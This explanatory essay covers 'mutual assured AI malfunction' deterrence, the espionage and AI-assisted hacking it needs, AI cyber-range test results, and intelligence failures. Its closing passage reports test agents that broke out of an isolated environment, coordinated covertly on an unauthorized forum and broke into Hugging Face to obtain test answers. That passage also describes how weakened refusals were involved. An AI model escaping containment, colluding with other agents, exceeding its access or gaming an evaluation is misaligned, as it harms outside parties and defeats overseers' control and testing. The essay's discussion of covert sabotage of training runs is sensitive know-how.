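# The military cyber and intelligence AI needed to deter rival AI projects

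## The sabotage threat and the tools it requires

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed arrangement in which rival states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each nuclear power knew that a first strike would lead to its own destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and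 the armed forces.

To threaten sabotage, a state needs spies who can see what a rival is building and hackers who can disrupt it, and both increasingly use advanced AI. So a policy of restraint, which means slowing, limiting or forgoing AI that could give one state dominance, appears to require militarization, which means armed forces and intelligence agencies building and fielding AI. Whether a state can have restraint without militarization depends first on what it would threaten to do and why.

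### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a state builds superintelligence, its rivals have reason to be afraid whether or not the state keeps control of it.

If the builder keeps control, it will have superhuman scientists and engineers working for it alone, and it could field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. The paper names several such "superweapons", but the deeper worry is that nuclear deterrence would stop working. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that nuclear submarines can no longer hide, and of a missile defense good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. A country that could no longer retaliate would depend on its rival's restraint to survive.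 Promises of good behavior would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay answering MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use.

If the builder loses control instead, the danger reaches every country, including the builder's allies.

Deterring rival AI projects would not be urgent if the leading countries stayed a few months apart. Hendrycks and his coauthors think they might not, because of a possible "intelligence recursion" in which AI does research autonomously, rather than assisting people as it does today, and produces ever better AI. In the interview, Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, all copies of one AI working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A small lead could then become a very large one. Hendrycks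 and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to notice and act. They treat the recursion as the activity most worth deterring.

The fear is open to dispute. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even an early superintelligence might struggle to cancel a nuclear arsenal. Command systems can sit on networks with no outside connection, and an attack on the missiles would probably miss some, perhaps dozens of warheads. Delaney also notes that the size of the gap between two countries matters, since no country wins the moment it reaches superintelligence. Even so, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence.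 That expectation is enough for MAIM, because a government that believes it faces subjugation has a motive for sabotage whether or not the belief is correct.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from quiet and narrow to loud and broad.

The sabotage threat begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is. This does no damage, but every later step depends on it because a saboteur has to know what to hit.

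The next step is covert sabotage. A planted or blackmailed insider tampers with a model's training data or its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), or hackers quietly degrade the training run so that the finished system performs poorly. Ideally, the victim blames its own engineers. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

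When secrecy proves too limiting, a state can launch overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or the power plant beside it. The victim will then know it was attacked, and probably by whom.

The next level of escalation is kinetic attacks, which use physical force, such as missile strikes on data centers. The paper describes these as probably unnecessary. The highest level is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or escalates along existing paths to war between great powers. Delaney's list is grimmer and includes the frequent assassination of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would burn out electronics across a continent.

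*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors forestalling advanced AI altogether, gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The other side has a chance to back down, and a state that does not know how well its milder measures work can try them before deciding whether it needs harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a small act of sabotage can show what a state will not tolerate when talks have failed to make that clear.

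Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM threatens preemption, whereas the nuclear deterrence it alludes to threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, states disrupt a rival's AI project when they judge it an imminent threat, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They conclude that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who sabotaged its project, since the risk of sabotage alone can discourage a project. But preemption requires the deterring state to have the means of sabotage ready while the rival's project is still under way.

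*Superintelligence Strategy* refers in its abstract to the "relative ease" of sabotaging a threatening AI project, and on that ground it presents MAIM as a description of the current situation as well as a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the claim that sabotage is relatively easy in September 2025. They argued that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily bury them out of reach of missiles. They also argued that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all this would spend time and money that its competitors were spending on better models. In an interview, Hendrycks suggested that a single unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack would show a foreign government nearly everything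 going on at the leading American labs.

Critics dispute much of this, both that outsiders could see enough and that sabotage would do more than delay.

### What the proposal says about cyber and intelligence tools

Superintelligence Strategy openly relies on hackers and spies. An early table of problems that a strategy must address includes preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers and surveilling rival projects. To keep a MAIM regime stable, the chapter on deterrence recommends, among other things, that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for disabling threatening AI projects. An appendix on measurement uses the number of critical zero-days as its gauge for MAIM. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, and serious cyberattacks typically exploit such flaws.

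*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same three writers published the same week as the paper, makes the case more bluntly for a general audience. It argues that a credible threat of offense is likely the best defense, and that this means "expanding our cyberattack capabilities and enhancing surveillance of adversary AI programs."

Even if sabotage is already easy, the plan calls for better cyber tools because they would make the threat less dangerous to carry out. In an interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks explained that missiles can already destroy a data center, but firing one at another great power would be extremely escalatory. He said that better spying, and better cyberattacks on data centers and the power plants around them, would make the deterrent more credible and missiles unnecessary. Delaney lends this some support by observing that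 states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects fall far outside accepted conduct.

In its chapter on competitiveness, the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues also recommends AI for cyber offense as a source of military strength, without tying it to stopping anyone's superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the strategy for lay readers, lists AI-enhanced weapons, intelligence systems and AI-assisted command under competitiveness too. The paper therefore recommends AI-assisted hacking both to hold rivals back and to get ahead of them. An observer could not tell which purpose a country had just from seeing it build such tools.

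The paper denies, in its list of questions and answers, that it advocates attacks. It recommends that states make the threat clear and stable, in the hope that nobody has to carry it out. Delaney usefully distinguishes MAIM as a forecast of what frightened states will do from MAIM as advice about what they should do. The forecast alone doesn't commit the paper to recommending anything, but its call to expand the arsenal is advice.

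Hendrycks and Khoja do not think they are asking for anything very new. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber command, the part of the armed forces that fights on computer networks, already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

### Denial, punishment and credibility

What these tools must do depends on the kind of deterrence a state is attempting. MIRI describes deterrence as making an action less attractive by imposing costs on it, and classifies deterrence by the type of cost.

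Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it more likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would probably be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment threatens a separate harm that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeded, as when states threaten economic sanctions against an invader. Most of MAIM's ladder is denial, since a state that expects rivals to cripple its project before completion has less reason to start one. The top rung, which threatens things other than AI, is punishment, and MIRI faults the proposal for crossing from one into the other. The peer-reviewed article *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* notes that the two strategies overlap. Under MAIM, for example, wrecking a data center worth billions would both stop a project and impose a large financial loss on its owner.

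Denial and punishment make different demands on hackers. MIRI, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, reports that denial is generally steadier and less escalatory when credible, but may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. A state that might gain lasting dominance may well accept a delay. Denial by cyber means therefore requires tools that work reliably against a particular, well-guarded target. Punishment requires less precision. A government with missiles or an important export market already has the means to punish, but lacks a way to use them without starting a worse conflict.

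Hendrycks and Khoja think this standard for denial is too high. They argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. They see deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, so even a partial risk can contribute to it.

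Either way, the rival has to believe the threat. MIRI breaks credibility into capability, which is the technical means to carry out the threat, and will, which is the resolve to do so despite the consequences for the state that acts. Some of MAIM's rungs are weaker on capability and others on will. The United States or China could clearly hit a large building with a missile, but a rival may doubt that either would. A government could plausibly order a cyberattack, since governments already do, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether the attack would work. The case for better cyber tools is therefore mainly about improving capability on the rungs where will is least in question.

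### The argument that restraint brings militarization

All this can be put as a short argument.

1. Restraint rests on a credible threat of sabotage.
2. That threat rests on good intelligence and good cyber tools.
3. The best such tools now come from advanced AI.
4. Building them is military adoption of AI.

Therefore restraint brings militarization.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the first premise by arguing that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some robust way to detect violations and deny their benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, in deterrence's favor, that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its adversary while speeding itself up. MIRI does not reject threats, but it would tie them to something earlier and easier to observe than automated research, such as making advanced chips or gathering computing power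 into data centers. Such threats might depend less on hackers.

Writers with no stake in the original proposal support premise 2. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats a regime of threatened sabotage as one of several possible futures, holds that the regime would be stable only if each side had sufficient visibility and sabotage capability. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

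Premise 3 has changed most since the proposal appeared. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about capable AI hackers mostly as a future danger. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking a year since the book of that name, credit Anthropic's Mythos model with nation-state-level hacking ability by March 2026. In August, according to Bilge's *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on its own scale, in one of its models. Both essays come from campaigners against superintelligence, who have reason to stress such news, but the second reports OpenAI's own assessment. Private companies made these systems, so a country whose companies have the best tools would still need to get them into its cyber command.

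Premise 4 is about that step, and it is close to true by definition, because an intelligence agency or military command that takes up AI for spying and hacking is militarizing AI in the sense used here. The definition leaves open how much of this would be new. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these agencies would prepare such operations anyway, a policy of restraint might add a great deal of military AI or hardly any.

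The argument does not show that MAIM contradicts itself, because MAIM does not ask states to stop developing AI. Hendrycks expects them to go on competing in robotics, chips and drones, and a country could give up intelligence recursion while still fielding AI hackers. But AI hacking is closer than robotics to the capabilities MAIM is meant to deter. According to MIRI, the paper's appendix lists highly sophisticated cyberattack as a "critical capability", next to expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Asked in the interview which AI capabilities might give states a reason for sabotage, Hendrycks allowed that some form of cyber could.

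"Restraint brings militarization" can be read in two ways, which need different evidence. On the strong reading, no arrangement could, even in principle, restrain states from racing without also putting AI in military hands. Premise 3 is that the *best* tools come from advanced AI, but the strong reading requires that no other tools would be sufficient. Premise 1 would also have to rule out every form of restraint that works without sabotage. A single workable counterexample would refute the strong reading, such as a treaty that inspectors enforce or a threat that human spies and conventional weapons could sustain.

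On the weak reading, states that set out to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage will in practice end up building military cyber and intelligence AI, given the technology, agencies and rivalries of the late 2020s. A critic who proposes a treaty to prevent this would have to show that governments could reach it from their current position and would want to.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence can begin with each nation's own capabilities and "mature into a system of international verification", in which agreed checks such as data center inspections take over some of the work of espionage. The militarization could then turn out to be a step toward verification. But they also want inspections to be backed by the threat of disabling a violator's project, so someone would have to maintain the ability to carry out that threat.

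## Finding out what a rival AI project is doing

Every step on the escalation ladder above espionage depends on accurate intelligence. An intelligence agency has to find the computers a rival could use, determine whether any serve a dangerous project, and judge how close that project is to the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. It then has to report back in time for its government to respond.

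Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the United States and China would probably misjudge each other's AI progress, and that false positives and false negatives could both be disastrous. In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. In a false negative, analysts might miss a real advance, such as a powerful new model design, and learn of it only once China had superintelligence. Arnold calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a necessary starting point for deterrence, but thinks the proposal understates how hard it is to see what a rival is doing.

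### Locating the computing power

Finding the hardware is the easiest part. Satellites can photograph large data centers, and records of chip sales, construction and electricity supply help analysts narrow the search. AI helps mainly by going through far more images and records than people can. The American military already has software of this kind. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, includes AI models that detect objects in imagery (Defense One, 2026). It finds potential targets by comparing open sources with the military's own databases.

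Private firms sell similar analysis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Chinese company MizarVision claims on its website that it quickly located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran and exposed the refueling patterns of carrier groups. The company does not disclose where it gets its satellite, flight and shipping data, and it has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Still, a data center is easier to find than a carrier group because it doesn't move. Object-recognition software also predates chatbots by years, so an agency could do much of this work without the newest AI.

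Monitoring is harder because there are many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, and some of these labs spread their work over many sites. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, when AI development may be less centralized. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist yet, and might not exist until a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

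An agency can also know where a building is but be wrong about what it is used for. In late February 2026, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, investigators found that the central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that did not exchange data with one another. The right information about the building never reached the people who needed it. An agency could likewise know the location of every one of a rival's data centers and be wrong about what happens inside them.

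### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

*Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to learn to tell destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones, partly so that nobody destroys a data center that only runs consumer services. But from above, a data center training a new model can look much like one running an existing model for customers. Finding out what the chips are doing means intercepting communications, recruiting insiders or breaking into the developer's network.

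Working with a rival's armed forces is a weak sign that an AI project is suspect, because militaries also use commercial AI. According to the Pentagon's report on China's military, which DefenseScoop (2025) covered, China's armed forces can draw on recent private-sector AI breakthroughs. The Pentagon does much the same. In December 2025 it opened a platform that gave its staff Google's Gemini and announced that models from Elon Musk's company xAI would follow. A Chinese analyst who treated military customers as a warning sign would therefore have to flag Google.

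As MIRI points out, a deeper difficulty is that AI capabilities advance together. A company that sets out to build the best programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so a spy who had read every planning document might still misjudge the project.

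AI can at least help analysts process the intelligence they collect. In a 2019 US operation called Sable Spear, Fortune (2024) reports, a contractor used generative AI to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases, which saved many hours of work. In a speech covered in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that faster AI-assisted collection and analysis make possible missions that would have been out of reach years ago. He also warned that simple AI tools let hostile actors undermine leaders' confidence in digital information.

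That warning applies to MAIM. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to put out false information, perhaps with AI's help, to make its project look less advanced than it is. An agency that uses AI to read more documents will also take in more of this false information.

### Judging how far a project has got

Once an agency has found a suspicious project, it has to estimate the project's progress. The visible measures are computing power, chips and data centers. Arnold considers them unreliable because a rival can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient learning from data, none of which shows up in a satellite photograph. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to build than American frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.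 Unlike DeepSeek, a government racing secretly for superintelligence would not publish its model.

Published test scores are a poor guide too. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that the gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A model's abilities can also grow after its main training. MIRI notes that developers extend them with further training and with software that lets the model act as an agent, and that they cannot fully predict the results.

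The best evidence is therefore probably in the developer's own files and conversations. Something close to a test of Hendrycks's claim about Slack and the American labs became public in October 2026.

Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to the American government and to companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a bug bounty program that invites outsiders to find and report its security flaws. Under that program, Cathedral's researchers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, HR and IT systems.

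The Chinese news site Phoenix's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) draws on a Washington Post story about a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic says they also reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems, or the weights.

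Anthropic disputes what the intrusion proves. Its spokesperson said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the program's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though companies everywhere struggle with this.

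The Cathedral intrusion was much more promising as a way to judge a lab's progress than as a way to steal its model weights. Staff discussing an advanced model may well mention whether AI has taken over the research, which would be hard to tell from the weights alone. The episode therefore supports the idea that a foreign government could see inside an American lab. It also supports the claim that AI is useful for getting in, since AI agents found the way in.

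Cathedral's success is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Cathedral only needed to get in once, while an agency monitoring a rival would have to stay in unnoticed for months, and Anthropic quickly noticed some of Cathedral's activity. Second, the test was on an American company. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. In America's favor, leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which anyone can then study. MAIM requires both sides to see each other's projects well enough, and Cathedral's success is evidence mainly about what Beijing could learn.

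### Noticing in time

Accurate intelligence is useless if it arrives too late. Arnold worries that a lab might make a breakthrough, and deploy it or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understand what has happened. A government with only partial evidence would then have to choose between waiting for more and attacking at once. If each side knows that the other faces the same choice, both have a reason to strike early. Arnold doubts that espionage could work fast enough in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "fast takeoff", a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

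Hendrycks and Khoja forecast that an intelligence recursion would take months to years. David Abecassis, a critic they quote, thinks it could take days to weeks. Nobody has observed one, so neither forecast has been tested, and the red line is workable only if the longer forecast is right.

The slower forecasts still leave less time than they seem to, because they count from the start of the recursion. The agency first has to notice it, then check the evidence and persuade a government to act. MIRI also expects no clear starting date. AI's contribution to research grows gradually, and a state can move toward the line in steps too small to justify a response on their own, a tactic known as salami slicing. Gradual change gives watchers more time to gather evidence, but it makes it hard to decide on any given day that the evidence is enough.

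AI can shorten the time between collecting information and warning a government about it. This speed is one of the main reasons for agencies to use AI, but it carries a risk that the American military appears to have run into in the spring of 2026.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military during the war with Iran, according to which a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode.

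Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship*, recounts CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war." CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

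The government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened (IANS, 2026, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

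If CNN's sources are right, the spies had collected enough information and the error arose in the analysis. The familiar format seems to have made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that a person supervised the AI throughout, so human involvement did not protect against the error until somebody went back to the underlying evidence. CNN also reported that American agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures and have no single standard for checking the output. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

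The closer look revealed the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. A similar mistake about an AI project would be harder to catch at the last moment and harder to recognize afterwards. Sailors who board a ship can open the containers and see that they were wrong, but hackers who corrupt a harmless training run may never find out that it was harmless.

### Why most alarms could be false

An agency with quite accurate tools could still find that most of its alarms were false, because dangerous projects are rare.

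Suppose a rival country has 20 large AI projects, and one of them has crossed the red line. The agency's warning system flags 90% of projects that have crossed the line and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a system that achieved them would be rather good.

On average the system will flag 0.9 dangerous projects (90% of one) and 1.9 harmless ones (10% of 19). Only about 32% of its alarms (0.9 of 2.8) will be true, so an alarm is more likely to be false than true, even though the system classifies 90% of projects correctly.

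The table shows what happens if the system improves in different ways.

| Warning system | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous projects, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones | 0.90 | 1.90 | 32% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.00 | 1.90 | 34% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 83% |
| Two independent systems, each 90% and 10%, that must both raise the alarm | 0.81 | 0.19 | 81% |

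Detecting every dangerous project would barely improve an agency's warnings, because false alarms would still outnumber true ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of alarms that are true to about 83%. An agency that wants warnings it can act on should therefore put most of its effort into ruling out harmless projects, the task for which satellite images are least useful.

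Requiring a second system to agree does almost as well, but it misses the dangerous project more often (19% of the time instead of 10%). It works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. Two analysts who ask the same chatbot about the same intercepts are not independent, and neither is a second AI that rewrites the first one's conclusions, as seems to have happened with the Chinese ship. A human source inside the project would be a better second check on a conclusion drawn from intercepted messages.

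Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the agency would raise about two false alarms a year if it reviewed the 19 harmless projects every month and each month's errors were independent of the last.

This arithmetic is also why a few successes prove little about a warning tool. Fortune reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct prediction does not show how often the same system would have forecast invasions that never came. A state relying on MAIM would need to know how many of its alarms would be wrong, and an AI's 80% confidence estimate does not establish that. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI anywhere in the chain of nuclear warning and decision may give leaders false confidence in what they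 are seeing.

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. A 32% chance that a project has crossed the line is enough reason to assign more spies or ask the rival government about it, but a poor reason for sabotage. A state that sabotaged every project its system flagged would hit about two harmless projects for each dangerous one, and each mistake could bring retaliation.

Deterrence still works at these error rates. If sabotage followed every alarm, a project that crossed the line would face a 90% chance of attack and one that stayed back a 10% chance, so projects would still have a strong incentive to stay back. Poor intelligence damages the stability of MAIM more than it weakens the threat, because false alarms start unnecessary fights.

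### Can threats win the transparency they need?

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to have the rival open its AI projects to inspection. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to give the rival a reason to agree. MIRI objects that this argument is circular, because a state can threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line only if it can tell when the rival has crossed it. If it needs inspections to tell, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

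MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A rival must have to cross the line to do what the deterring state wants to prevent, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. MIRI thinks fully automated AI research fails these conditions, because the step from acceptable use to decisive advantage is so short that monitoring would have to be almost perfect.

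MIRI sees one way around this circular problem. A state could threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, including things unrelated to AI, until its rival agrees to transparency. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist what amounts to blackmail, and adds that information obtained this way would need the closest scrutiny. It would rather draw the line earlier, at chipmaking or large data centers, and accept a delay to other benefits of advanced AI.

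Hendrycks and Khoja think critics demand too much precision from red lines, because ambiguous ones can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws against "unreasonable" conduct also restrain people without defining the term precisely.

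The grid example shows that a threat can work when its threshold is vague. But if hackers blacked out the eastern United States, everyone would know within minutes, and the only doubt would be whether Washington considered it bad enough to respond. If a rival automated its AI research, other governments might not know. Even with a vague threshold, deterrence would still require a way to monitor rival projects.

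They answer Arnold's objection by saying that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It is less help to a government trying to carry out MAIM, because the government still has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to act.

Their best answer to MIRI is that transparency can grow in stages. States would start with the spying they can already do and with deliberately vague warnings, then make the warnings more exact through continuing talks. Each side would come to prefer some visibility over an all-out race, and so accept inspections. They add that if automated research proved too late a place to draw the line, the same transparency would let states enforce an earlier one. This does not get out of MIRI's circle in one step, but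 it may not need to. Monitoring too poor to justify sabotage, such as a 32% alarm, can still justify demanding an explanation, and a rival with a harmless project would have some reason to give one.

It is uncertain whether a lab would open its training records to foreign inspectors, because access that reassures a rival can also help it catch up. Arnold points out that spying to check on a rival's progress is close to stealing its secrets to get there first. The records might reveal the methods that keep the lab ahead, so even an innocent lab has a good reason to refuse, and an agency could not take the refusal as proof of guilt.

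## Disrupting a rival project by cyber means

A government that is confident a rival has crossed the red line might order its hackers to delay the rival's work, corrupt its results or damage its equipment. The hackers would first need access, meaning a hidden foothold in the target's systems, and would then have to use it to cause a loss the rival cannot quickly recover from. AI has made access much easier to gain, but there is less evidence that it has made lasting damage easier to cause.

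### AI on the test range

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to take them over without human help.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

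AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the test network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. The range is relevant to sabotage because data centers depend on cooling and power equipment. But the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's later tests, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

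AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI laboratory more closely than earlier ranges did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security than its predecessors and that its designers did not plant a route for the models to find.

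Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

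AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the security company Irregular's tests of models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, in each case at least double the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a loose guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A top AI laboratory guarding a secret project would presumably want defenses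 of about that difficulty.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test accidentally led AI agents to break into Hugging Face, an AI company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had weakened their usual refusals for the test and kept them in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents broke out, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

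The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), relays the findings of investigators whom the independent evaluator METR sent to OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized forum, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

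Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how agents spread through several internal computing clusters over a weekend and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

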